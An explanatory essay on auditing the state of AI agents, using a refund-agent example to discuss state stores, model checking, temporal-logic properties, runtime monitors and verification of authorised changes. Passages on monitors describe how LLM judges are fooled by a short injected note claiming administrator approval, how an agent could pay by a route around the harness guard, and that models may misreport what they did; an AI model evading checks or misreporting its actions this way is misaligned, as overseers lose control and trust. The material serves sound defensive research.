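# Auditing how AI agents carry state from one step to the next

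## What an agent carries from step to step, and what an auditor needs to know

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model sees the result before it chooses again. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests work this way, as do customer-service agents that look up orders and issue refunds. Each choice depends on the agent's *state*, which is everything from earlier steps that can affect what it does next, such as text in the prompt, a saved note, a changed file or a block of numbers on a server. An auditor needs access to that state to determine before a run what the agent could do, to stop it halfway through a mistake, or to work out a week later why it paid the wrong person. How much access the auditor can get depends a good deal on the state's form.

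### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by drawing a token from its prediction, adding that token to the text and predicting again. The text it receives at a given step is its *context*. Tool calling turns a model into an agent. The model writes text in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments, and an ordinary program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, *Inference After Coding Agents*, 2026). This program is the *harness*. Under the definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness also determines what the model receives, where state goes, how to recover from failures and when the run may stop.

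*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends a prompt to OpenAI's server, and the model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the request and the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Codex keeps its requests stateless, meaning that each one contains the whole conversation and the server doesn't need to store it. The server can reuse its earlier computation, though. Models of this kind turn text into vectors as they process it, and the *KV cache* stores the vectors from text already processed.

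None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that the model therefore retains nothing from one conversation to the next except what someone puts back into its context. Any state that persists must be stored outside the weights. They also note that the model draws its tokens at random, so the same context can lead to different outputs. Even a perfect copy of the state determines only the probabilities of the next action.

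There are exceptions in research, such as *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which updates a small add-on set of weights while the agent is still working. Success rates rose by up to 5.0 percentage points on ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based household tasks, and by up to 4.9 on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Lite. A full log of prompts no longer captures such an agent's state, because the network's weights at step 50 differ from those at step 1.

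For the usual case, *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) offers a compact formal model. Write *s* for the state, *p* for the function that builds a prompt from it, *M* for the model and *h* for the harness. One step then runs as follows:

- The harness builds the prompt *p(s)*.
- The model returns a completion *c*, which it draws from the distribution *M(p(s))*.
- The harness computes the next state, *s′ = h(s, c)*.

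Both *p* and *h* are deterministic code, so all the randomness comes from *M*. Real tools add randomness of their own, which is why *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the environment a separate state that responds to each action with some randomness. The language model receives only *p(s)*, so a fact that the harness holds but leaves out of the prompt cannot influence the model's choice at that step, provided the server's cache matches the prompt. The fact can still influence a choice ten steps later if the harness includes it in the prompt then.

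### A refund

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. The agent must verify the order, get a supervisor's approval, pay the refund once and close the case. If nothing goes wrong, that takes four tool calls.

Suppose instead that the supervisor answers after two hours. By then the conversation has grown long, and the harness has replaced the early part with a summary. The agent calls the payment service, and the call times out. The money may have gone out and only the confirmation got lost, or nothing may have happened. The customer may get $80 if the agent tries again, or nothing if it closes the case.

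This is hard to check because no single action looks wrong. A $40 payment is correct only if it has been approved and has not already been made. The published test agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) has a very similar job with eight duties, most of which also depend on earlier steps. A checker who sees only the payment call cannot tell whether the agent met any of its duties to verify the customer before acting on the order, confirm eligibility before moving money, refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised, or pass along only arguments that come from the goal or an earlier observation.

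### Four stores and eight transfers

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, sort an agent's state by where it sits. They count four stores.

The *working context* is the current prompt together with its KV cache. *Session history* is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores the session as an append-only log. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. *Persistent memory* outlives the run. A simple example is Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which gives the model a directory of files that it can create, read, update and delete, and that persist between sessions. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on. *Planarian* (2026) divides it into local machine state, such as files and running processes, and the state of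 outside network services. The shop can restore its own files from a copy, but it can't restore the payment company's ledger.

Eight kinds of transfer move content among these stores, or pass it to another agent.

| Transfer | What moves | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Results from the environment enter the context | The payment tool returns a timeout |
| Context assembly | Rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories enter the context | The harness loads the refund policy and an old note about the customer |
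| Compaction | Older turns go to session history; a shorter summary or placeholder stays in the context | A long order lookup shrinks to "order verified" |
| Memory write | Content from the context or session history enters persistent memory | The agent saves "prefers refunds by card" |
| Consolidation | The harness merges or rewrites memory entries | Two notes about the customer become one |
| Action | A tool call changes the environment | The agent sends $40 |
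| Rollback | The agent and its surroundings return to an earlier point | The harness undoes a failed attempt to close the case |
| Delegation | A task and part of the state go to a second agent with its own context | A fraud-checking agent receives the order number and the photo |

Shah and Kathrotia argue that an ordinary log of prompts and tool calls omits what crosses these boundaries, even though a transfer can let in unchecked content, lose something in a rewrite or restore only part of an earlier state. They also want the harness's own control records, meaning active approvals and the audit log, kept in a separate place where the agent cannot modify them. In the refund case, the agent can edit memory and a rollback cuts session history short, so a supervisor's approval recorded only in the transcript can be lost.

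### Explicit and latent state

An auditor can look for state in the four stores, but whether it is legible depends mainly on whether it is explicit or latent.

*Explicit state* consists of named fields or readable text outside the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it runs. An example is a database field that reads "approval: granted". *Latent state* consists of activations or cached vectors inside the model that have no text form, such as the vectors the server computed from the customer's complaint. Hu and colleagues similarly divide agent memory into token-level memory, memory in the model's parameters, and latent memory.

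Explicit state varies a lot in how structured it is. The approval field in "approval: granted" has perhaps three possible values, which a programmer can list. A summary that begins "the supervisor seemed fine with a refund" is also explicit, since anyone can read it, but nobody can list all the summaries the model might have written.

Some state fits neither description neatly. According to Bolin, when a Codex conversation grows too long, OpenAI's server replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation." The harness stores this item outside the model, in the user's own files, and sends it back with the next request, but the user cannot read it. An auditor without OpenAI's key cannot read it either, so for them it is effectively latent.

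A *transition* is the change from the state before a step to the state after it. For example, when the payment succeeds, the case moves from "approved, unpaid" to "approved, paid". A *finite-state machine* is a fixed list of states with a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. The gym assistant in *A Low-Code Approach for the Automatic Personalization of Conversational Agents* (2026) is a small example. It greets the user and waits in an idle state. A question about muscles moves it to a training-plan state, a question about food moves it to a nutrition state, and after each answer it returns to idle. Any other question moves it to a state in which a language model writes the reply, and the machine's rule does not determine what that reply will be.

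A *guard* is a condition that must hold before a transition may happen. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a retail customer asks for a refund to a Mastercard, but the order's record shows payment by gift card. Before the refund goes through, the harness checks whether the proposed destination appears in the order's payment history. It doesn't, so the harness sends the request back to the agent, which resubmits it with the gift card once the customer agrees. No language model has to interpret the conversation, because the harness compares one field with another.

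A network might internally hold a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden condition of the world. After the timeout, for example, it might assign a 70 percent chance that the money went out and a 30 percent chance that it did not. A *discrete abstraction* sorts the network's continuous internal states into a finite list, such as "takes the refund as paid" and "takes it as unpaid". If a faithful abstraction existed, an auditor could treat latent state much like a database field. Whether a given network has one is an empirical question.

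### Before, during and after a run

Proof, monitoring and audit ask for different things from the state.

A proof before the run has to cover every possible run. For the rule "pay once", the checker must show that no sequence of steps leads to a second payment. Named fields and guards make this feasible. In the notation above, the checker examines *h* to see whether any completion *c* could get a second payment past it, so the checker does not need to look inside the model. The proof still depends on the field matching what actually happened, and the timeout shows how it might not. This method is hard to apply to free text. Many real checks before deployment are more modest than proofs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes scans of code and configuration that can find gaps, such as an email tool with no logging, but do not certify how any run will go.

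A *monitor* is a program that reads events as they happen and flags or blocks those that break a rule. It needs the present event and enough of the past, but no list of possible futures. It must receive the payment request before the payment service does, and it must keep a record of the first payment for as long as a second one would be wrong. That is a reason to store the record in its own field rather than in a context that the harness may summarise. Nian and colleagues identify this stage as the only one at which a system can both watch a live action and create protected evidence of it.

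An audit conducted after a run relies on the *trace*, the recorded sequence of events in that run: for example, order found, approval requested, approval granted, payment sent, timeout. The auditor can combine traces from several systems and take as long as the case requires, but cannot add a field that nobody recorded.

### The auditor's questions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and after it. Four questions about state follow from this principle.

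If an agent resends its whole prompt at each step, an auditor can recover much of its state from saved requests. After compaction, as Anthropic notes, the removed messages are recoverable only if something stored them. Nian and colleagues hold that the relevant unit for the record is the action a policy covers, such as a tool call or an approval, and not every latent state of the model. Shah and Kathrotia disagree and want cache identifiers recorded as well. Nian and colleagues seem right if the question is whether the refund complied with the rules. But to explain why the model requested a second payment, the auditor may need to know what else could have influenced it, including vectors left over from text that the harness had already deleted.

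*Provenance* is the record of where a piece of state originated and what has happened to it since. The note "prefers refunds by card" deserves more trust if the customer wrote it than if the agent picked it up from a web page. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) models each stored item as a record with eight fields. These are the item's content, type, time, scope and provenance, whether it may change, the authority that lets it influence an action, and a link to the decisions it affected. According to the paper, most memory systems represent only the content explicitly.

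When an auditor asks whether a change was allowed, Nian and colleagues insist on three possible verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. They prove that the verdict is undecidable if the rule depends on a field that is missing from every step that could bear on it, however many events the log contains. Suppose the shop requires refunds to be approved by a supervisor other than the one who sold the kettle. If the log omits the approvers' names, an auditor can't tell whether any of the refunds complied, even with ten thousand approvals on record.

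A trace that shows one payment could come from a run with one payment or from a run with two payments and a missing entry. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may help distinguish these cases, though they regard the measurement problem as open. Tampering is easier to detect than a missing entry. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks every link that follows. A digital signature lets an outsider check the log without trusting the shop. Neither method reveals an event that was never logged. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the entries, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, but they still list unlogged side channels as an open problem.

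## Theory: what can be proved when states and transitions are written down

We can prove before a run that guards on named fields rule out a bad outcome, using a fairly simple method that is much older than language models.

### Searching every state

A *finite transition system* consists of a finite set of states, some of which are starting states, and a list of the pairs (*s*, *s′*) for which a single step can lead from *s* to *s′*. A state is *reachable* if some chain of steps leads to it from a starting state. To prove that an agent never does some bad thing, a checker marks the states in which the bad thing has happened and shows that none of them is reachable. Breadth-first search does this mechanically:

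1. Put the starting states in a queue and on a list of states already seen.
2. Take the first state out of the queue. If it is bad, stop and report the path that led there.
3. Otherwise find every state one step away, and add those not yet seen to both the queue and the list.
4. Go back to step 2. If the queue is empty, no bad state is reachable.

No state enters the queue twice, so with finitely many states the search must end.

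Suppose the refund agent's harness keeps three fields. The control state is new, verified, approved, payment sent or closed. A flag shows whether the approval has been used. The amount falls into one of three bands (up to $50, up to $500, or more), because the shop wants a more senior approver for larger refunds. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 configurations. Tracking exact amounts in cents would give half a million configurations for refunds up to $500 alone, and no rule in the shop treats $40.00 differently from $40.01.

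| Step | From | Guard | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | new | the order exists | verified |
| Approve | verified | the approver is senior enough for the band | approved |
| Pay | approved | the approval is unused | payment sent, approval now used |
| Confirm | payment sent | the payment company confirms | closed |
| Time out | payment sent | no answer arrives | approved |

The checker assumes that the model may request any step at any time and that the harness refuses any request whose guard fails. The result therefore holds however poorly the model chooses steps.

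For the $40 kettle, the search starts at (new, unused) and moves to (verified, unused), (approved, unused) and then (payment sent, used). That configuration has two successors, (closed, used) and (approved, used). The first has no outgoing transitions, and the only transition from the second is another payment, which the guard forbids. The queue is then empty, so the search ends after six configurations, or 18 of the 30 if it covers all three bands.

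That search can miss a double payment, though. If the programmer forgot the guard on payment, (approved, used) would lead to (payment sent, used), which is already on the list, so the search would end without reporting an error. The fields show that the agent used the approval but not how many times it paid. The checker therefore runs a small monitor alongside the system, with three states: no payment, one payment, and more than one. Each pairing of a configuration with a monitor state counts as a state of a larger system, which has at most 30 × 3 = 90 states. Without the guard, the search now reaches "more than one" after five steps: verify, approve, pay, time out, pay. Breadth-first search visits nearer states first, so this is the shortest route to a double payment, and the programmer can read it as a bug report. With the guard, the search still finds 18 reachable combinations, none with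 a second payment.

The monitor can stop counting at "more than one" because the rule treats two payments the same as seven. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a general version of this for spending caps and quotas. If a counter only goes up, and rules compare it only with fixed limits, the checker can treat all values above the limit as the same. If each customer has a separate counter, the checker needs to follow only one representative customer, however many the shop has.

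*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies the same search to agents built with frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, which let a developer lay out an agent as a graph whose nodes are model calls, tool calls and human reviews. Agentproof extracts the graph from the developer's code, pairs it with a monitor and searches the result. To check whether every path to a sensitive tool passes a human reviewer, it deletes the reviewer nodes and searches again. If the sensitive tool is still reachable, there is a way around the reviewer. Of 18 workflows that the researchers wrote, 27 percent had structural defects such as dead ends, and 55 percent broke a rule requiring human review. These figures are weak evidence of how common such faults are, because the test set was built to contain them. The more informative result is that Agentproof takes under a second on graphs of up to 5,000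 nodes. The graph stays small because it leaves out the data that flows through it, including the model's output.

### State explosion and unlimited text

Adding data makes the search slower. Suppose the harness adds 20 yes/no facts to the refund case, such as whether the customer sent a photo and whether the kettle was on sale. Each fact doubles the number of combinations, so the bound rises from 90 to 90 × 2²⁰ = 94,371,840. This growth is called *state explosion*. A computer that examines a million states a second would need about a minute and a half to search that many, and about three years if there were 40 extra facts. The number of reachable states may be much smaller than the bound, but nobody knows that before searching.

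A proof can sometimes avoid the search by using an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. For the refund agent, one invariant is "the number of payments is 0 while the approval is unused and 1 once it is used". This is true of a new case. The Pay step requires an unused approval, so the count is 0 beforehand; the step raises it to 1 and marks the approval as used. No other step changes the count or the approval. The statement therefore holds in every reachable state, and adding 20 or 2,000 facts makes no difference unless a new step sends money or resets the approval, such as a rollback that restores "unused" after the money has been sent.

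Finding invariants takes skill, and language models can now help people do it. In *Tether* (2026), a language model receives a written policy for an agent, a starting state and a description of a bad state. Within a fixed search budget, it tries either to prove that the policy keeps the bad state out of reach or to produce a candidate counterexample. A proof that passes its check is valid whether a person or a model wrote it. One of the paper's benchmark policies has 24 rules and a long list of exemptions, enough for a human reader to lose track.

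A single memory field that holds free text without a length limit gives the system infinitely many states, and the queue may never empty. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses a simple construction to show that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a system is safe. An agent asks a computer to run a harmless program *p* on an input and, if *p* finishes, asks for a dangerous program *q*. The agent is unsafe exactly when *p* finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such an agent is safe could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

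This argument applies to a language model with external memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that agents with modules for decision, execution and memory can compute anything a general computer can, given inputs of unlimited length, even if the network's numbers have finite precision. The difficulty also arises without text. Ray proves that it is impossible to decide in general whether a rule can ever be broken, even in a rule language with just two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero.

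Real machines have finite memory. Franco and Gershenson prove that safety becomes decidable when context, values and running time are all limited, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete. Roughly, a checker needs only a reasonable amount of memory, but every known method may take exponentially long in the worst case. Even a context of 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different contents.

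Despite these results, it is possible to prove that the refund agent pays only once. The guard on payment refuses the second request whatever the memory contains, so the proof doesn't have to predict what the model will do with that text. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) comes close to suggesting that no such proof is possible. It names "This agent stays within its refund limit" as a property that no analysis can decide correctly for all programs, by Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. The theorem applies to arbitrary programs, but the harness designer chooses a particular system for which the question is easy.

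This works only if every payment passes through the guard. If the agent can write and run code that holds the shop's payment credentials, it can pay by a route the harness doesn't control. A filter would then have to recognise every program that makes a payment, which Franco and Gershenson prove is impossible. They also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, two refund agents that each keep their own flag could each pay the customer $40, even though each agent's proof still holds.

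### "Never" and "eventually"

Many of the shop's rules concern the order of events rather than a single state. *Temporal logic* is a notation for such rules. It describes a trace, which here is an infinite sequence of states. A run that ends counts as repeating its last state forever. The symbol □ means "at every point from now on", ◇ means "at some point from now on", and ○ means "at the next step". For example, □(pay ⇒ approved) means that the agent pays only when the case is approved, and □(approved ⇒ ◇closed) means that every approved case eventually closes.

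The first rule is a *safety property*, which says that some bad thing never happens, and the second is a *liveness property*, which says that some good thing eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard definitions. If a trace σ breaks a safety property *P*, then there is a number *i* such that no trace starting with the first *i* states of σ is in *P*. If *P* is a liveness property, then every finite sequence of states α has a continuation β such that αβ is in *P*. An unapproved payment therefore breaks the first rule at a definite moment, whereas a case that has stayed open for six weeks hasn't yet broken the second, because it could still close tomorrow.

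Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the customer gets exactly one refund" splits into the safety property "never two refunds" and the liveness property "eventually one refund". An invariant, as above, proves the first, but the second needs something like a countdown, a quantity that falls with every step and can't fall forever.

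The refund agent fails the second kind of test. After a timeout, the case goes back to approved with its approval already used, and the guard against double payment blocks any further step. If the first payment never arrived, the customer gets nothing. One repair is to add a step in which a member of staff checks the payment company's records, settles what the customer is owed and closes the case. Every route then has at most five steps, and each step taken leaves fewer to go, so the case must close, provided that somebody eventually takes each available step. Because the supervisor might never answer, a liveness proof has to assume that they eventually will. The proof that the agent pays at most once didn't need that assumption.

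### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it sees only the steps of one run and can only stop that run. Such a monitor must meet three conditions, which together define safety. It must judge each run by itself, since it can't see the others. It must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. And it must stop a run that has violated the policy so far, even if later steps could correct the violation, since the run might end before they happen.

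Schneider's own example fits the refund case well. A customer pays for a service, and the policy requires the seller to then provide it. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else first, but it can't make the seller provide the service. If the seller stops after taking the money, the monitor has no action to block, and halting the run can't produce the missing service.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as "nobody waits more than 100 seconds", because time keeps passing after the monitor halts execution. It can enforce "nobody waits more than 100 execution steps" by halting execution before step 101.

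Ray proves a matching result for agents that act through tools, where a gate approves or blocks each call before it happens. No gate that leaves every rule-abiding run unchanged can enforce "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". If the gate allows the payment, the money has been sent and the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may change a run in which the confirmation would have followed. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment back until it saw the confirmation, but this doesn't help the shop, because its payment company confirms only payments it has received.

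Published specifications sometimes blur this distinction. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for Traditional Chinese Medicine consultations whose harness runs a nine-state machine: INIT, COLLECT, DIAGNOSE, PLAN, PRESCRIBE, REVIEW, FOLLOWUP, COMPLETED and ABORTED. The paper lists two formulas as safety invariants and says the harness enforces them at runtime. The first, □(PRESCRIBE ⇒ ◇(REVIEW ∨ ABORTED)), means that a review or an abort eventually follows every prescription.

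This is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider classify properties of this form, in which one kind of event must eventually follow another, as liveness whenever the second event is possible. A review could still come however long a consultation has been in PRESCRIBE. The second formula is indeed a safety property. It requires the machine to stay in COLLECT while its symptom-completeness score is below 0.6, unless a forced-advance rule applies, so leaving too early even once would violate it.

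The first formula may still hold for the system despite the wrong label. Besides stopping runs, the harness controls the next state and has timeout guards, so it may well move every prescription on to a review or an abort. But the mechanism the paper cites, rejecting illegal transitions, ensures only that nothing other than a review or an abort comes next. A proof would also have to show that the machine can't stay in PRESCRIBE forever, and Liu and colleagues leave model checking to future work. They are right that an auditor can test the formula on a log, as long as the consultation has finished. While a consultation is still running, its log can never show a violation.

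A monitor could detect violations of the rule if it were rewritten in either of two ways. The first would require the machine to enter REVIEW or ABORTED within five steps. The second would prohibit any prescription from reaching the patient before REVIEW. A clinic probably wants the second. The original formula doesn't guarantee it, because the formula would still hold if a patient took the medicine for a month before the review.

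All of this assumes that the monitor tracks what actually happens. Schneider considers a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor can enforce this only if it detects every way of sending a message, including some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and if the program can't overwrite the monitor's own variables. In the shop example, "pay" has to cover store credit and gift cards as well as bank transfers.

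### Showing that a change was authorised

So far the harness has made every change by rules fixed in advance. An agent that runs for months also consolidates its memories, revises its beliefs and moves to new software. Someone has to decide whether each proposed new version may replace the old one. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) specifies a check for such proposals.

They represent the agent's explicit state at time *t* as a record *X*ₜ with seven parts: event history, memory, knowledge, beliefs, relationships, governance rules and a description of itself. The model's weights are not included. Whoever proposes a change submits the old state, the new state and an ordered list of changes, Δₜ. The verifier then carries out the listed changes itself and compares the result with the submitted state:

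*X*ₜ₊₁ = Apply(*X*ₜ, Δₜ)

Apply is deterministic, so any mismatch means the new state contains something the list doesn't account for. For example, a proposal fails this check if it lists only the merging of two notes about a customer but also raises the agent's refund limit.

The list must also carry signed authorization. Each signature covers the agent's identity, the old state, the changes in order, their sources, and the signer's role and scope, so nobody can reuse it on another proposal. The verifier judges the authorization by the governance rules in the old state, so the changes in a proposal can't be used to authorize it. Further checks cover whether the history survives intact, whether dates are plausible, whether evidence supports each changed belief, and whether the change breaks a rule that nobody may amend. These checks are needed even when the signature is valid. For example,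 a person with the right to propose amendments may still propose deleting a rule that nobody may amend.

Each check returns pass, fail or unknown. The verdict is VALID only if every check passes. One failure makes it INVALID, even if other evidence is missing. If nothing fails but something is unknown, the verdict is INDETERMINATE. So a missing credential leads to INDETERMINATE, and a credential from somebody the rules exclude leads to INVALID. The scheme resembles the three audit verdicts of Nian and colleagues, but here the verdict determines whether a change may go ahead.

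The verifier needs this paperwork because, as He and Yu prove, it can't tell whether a change was authorised by inspecting the new state alone. Suppose two people each submit a proposal that starts from the same old state and ends in the same new state, but only one of them has the authority to make the change. A verifier that sees only the new state receives the same input in both cases, so it must either accept the unauthorised change or reject the authorised one. Randomising the decision doesn't help, because both proposals would still have the same probability of being accepted.

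In the shop, a field that reads "approval: granted" looks the same whether the supervisor or the agent wrote it. He and Yu give a starker example, an operation by which a program claims to be the agent's rightful successor. The operation leaves the state entirely unchanged, so even a perfect comparison of old and new states finds no difference. The theorem shows that the verifier needs some further input that differs between the two cases. It doesn't show that the input must be these particular signatures, and a protected log of who wrote what would also work.

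To test their implementation, He and Yu generated artificial records from 24 families of transition: ten legitimate, ten invalid and four with missing evidence. The verifier correctly classified all 576 held-out records in the main set. For comparison, a simpler check of the textual similarity between the old and new states admitted 60.0 percent of the 240 invalid records and rejected 51 of the 240 legitimate ones. A check of lineage alone, which confirms that the new state has an authentic link to the old one, admitted 80.0 percent of the invalid records. Full verification took a median of 6.21 milliseconds for small states and about 421 milliseconds for states with 1,024 records in each of the main parts.

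The perfect score shows only that the code follows its specification on synthetic records, because the labels came from the same written policy that the verifier implements. No real agent produced the records, and their evidence was already sorted into typed fields, whereas a deployed agent would have to extract it from conversations. The two simpler checks were easy to beat because they did not test whether a change was authorized. As He and Yu note, the verifier was not compared with an ordinary authenticated log that used the same evidence and rules.

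### Who decides that the facts are true

He and Yu also prove that a VALID verdict implies an admissible change, but the proof assumes that every individual check and every outside evaluator is correct. Every proof in this area depends on some assumption of this kind. The refund proof, for example, covers a field called "verified". If a language model sets that field after looking at a photo of a kettle, the proof does not establish whether the kettle is cracked.

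*Lean4Agent* (2026) makes the assumption explicit. It gives each workflow step conditions that must hold before it and conditions that should hold after it, then checks that the earlier steps establish what the later ones need. The check is sound if the model at each step produces what its description specifies. In the consultation agent, leaving DIAGNOSE requires a confidence of at least 0.7. The harness calculates this figure partly from the model's confidence in its own tokens, so a model that is confidently wrong can satisfy the guard.

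The rule may also be wrong. Someone has to translate "refund only damaged goods" into formal conditions, and language models often make mistakes when they do this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark in which models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language. Only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the translations had the right meaning. A checker can prove properties of an incorrect translation without detecting the error.

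Ray distinguishes facts that code can settle from facts that need judgement. Code can check whether a transfer would exceed a cap by doing a sum, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes interpretation, and in practice a model acting as judge does it. Ray's enforcement theorem takes such answers as given, then covers the case where they are sometimes wrong. If a judge misses a fraction β of violations, and its errors are independent, an attacker who makes *H* attempts gets at least one through with probability 1 − (1 − β)^*H*. For a judge that misses 5 percent of violations, that probability is 64 percent after 20 attempts.

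Stricter judges block more legitimate instructions. Ray scored 23 judges on 132 short instructions, some legitimate and some malicious. Calibrating them to miss at most 5 percent of violations made every judge block everything. At a target of 10 percent, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, still blocked 78 percent of the legitimate instructions. Blocking also changes what an agent tries next, which only experiments on running agents can measure. Judges are easy to mislead, too. Ray added a 16-token note to the text the judge saw, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. For 8 of the 11 judges in that test, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. A proof about the guard would not have revealed this effect, because the guard's code did not change.

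## Theory: why a network's learned state need not be discrete

The proofs in the previous section rely on a checker that searches through fields a programmer has named. A network has no such fields, and instead computes vectors of thousands of numbers as it reads. Someone must decide which vectors count as the same state before a checker can search the network's states the way it searches the refund agent's 30 configurations.

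### When two histories count as one state

In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode gave the standard criterion for when two histories, meaning sequences of past inputs, lead to the same state. Given a rule that accepts or rejects whole sequences, two histories lead to the same state if every possible continuation gets the same result after either one. If even one continuation gets different results, a machine that treated the histories alike would misclassify one of the two full sequences.

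Under the rule "never pay twice", the histories "order verified, refund approved" and "customer complained" are equivalent because either can be followed by one payment but not two. A history with one payment is different because another payment would break the rule. A history with two or more payments has already broken the rule, and nothing that follows can repair the violation. These three groups of histories match the three states of the monitor that the checker ran alongside the refund agent. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite-state machine can apply a rule exactly when the number of groups is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state per group.

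Some simple rules sort histories into infinitely many groups. Suppose the shop's books balance only if the number of returned kettles equals the number of refunds. After five refunds and no returns, it takes five returns to balance them, and after six refunds it takes six. Each number of unmatched refunds therefore needs its own state, so if refunds have no limit, no machine with finitely many states can apply the rule.

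*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) turns this idea into a test for models trained on tasks whose true machine is known. The tester takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. For histories that lead to different states, the tester checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are valid after only one of them. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the tester also has to choose a threshold below which a continuation counts as disallowed.

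When the task is to predict, states are defined by probabilities rather than verdicts. *Computational Mechanics* puts two histories in the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for all futures, of whatever length. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random binary digit. An observer who joins midway and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. One who sees "10" can't tell which of the two digits was random. In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is always 0 following "01", and is 0 only a quarter of the time following "10". An auditor who compared only the probabilities for the next digit would therefore mistake two different states for one.

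### A two-state world and a continuum of beliefs

Suppose the refund agent checks whether the payment service is working before it retries a payment. The service is either working or down, and it stays in the same condition from one check to the next with probability 0.9. Each check returns signal A for "working" or signal B for "down", and is right with probability 0.8. Since the agent never observes the service directly, the most useful thing it can carry forward is a belief *b*, the probability that the service is working given all the signals so far.

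Between checks the service may change, which turns *b* into

*p* = 0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*).

Signal A then changes *p* by Bayes' rule to

*b′* = 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)).

For signal B, 0.8 and 0.2 swap places. If the agent starts at 0.5 and receives A, A, then B, its belief changes as follows.

| Event | Calculation | Belief that the service works |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.5 |
| Signal A | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) | 0.80 |
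| The service may change | 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Signal A | 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.052) | 0.919 |
| The service may change | 0.9 × 0.919 + 0.1 × 0.081 | 0.835 |
| Signal B | 0.167 / (0.167 + 0.132) | 0.559 |

The order of the signals matters because the service can change, so an old signal counts for less than a recent one. The sequence A, B, A gives a belief of 0.753, and B, A, A gives 0.840. If the service could never change, every order of two As and one B would give 0.80, and the agent would only need to track how many more As than Bs it had seen. Each belief can lead to two new ones, so there are up to 2ⁿ different beliefs after *n* signals, which allows more than a million after 20.

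The agent can't merge any of these beliefs without losing accuracy. The next signal is A with probability 0.26 + 0.48*b*, so different beliefs always give different predictions and count as different causal states.

Han and Marcus (2018), in *Derivatives of Entropy Rate in Special Families of Hidden Markov Chains*, analyse this kind of world, with two hidden conditions and signals that are equally unreliable in both. They prove that in the long run the beliefs fill either a closed interval or a Cantor set, and that no single belief has positive probability. (A Cantor set is what remains after cutting a gap in the middle of an interval, then in the middle of each remaining piece, and so on forever. It has as many points as the interval.) With the numbers above, the beliefs fill the interval from about 0.036 to 0.964. If the signals were right 95 percent of the time, the beliefs would form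 a Cantor set, with none between about 0.31 and 0.69. Two different signal histories of the same length would then never lead to the same belief, so a single number, known exactly, would record every signal the agent had received.

This is typical of worlds with a few hidden states. In *Divergent Predictive States*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) report that optimal predictors of such processes generically have infinitely many states, a finding that goes back to work by David Blackwell in the 1950s. Trained networks can approximate these optimal predictors. Shai and colleagues found the geometry of such beliefs in the activations of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

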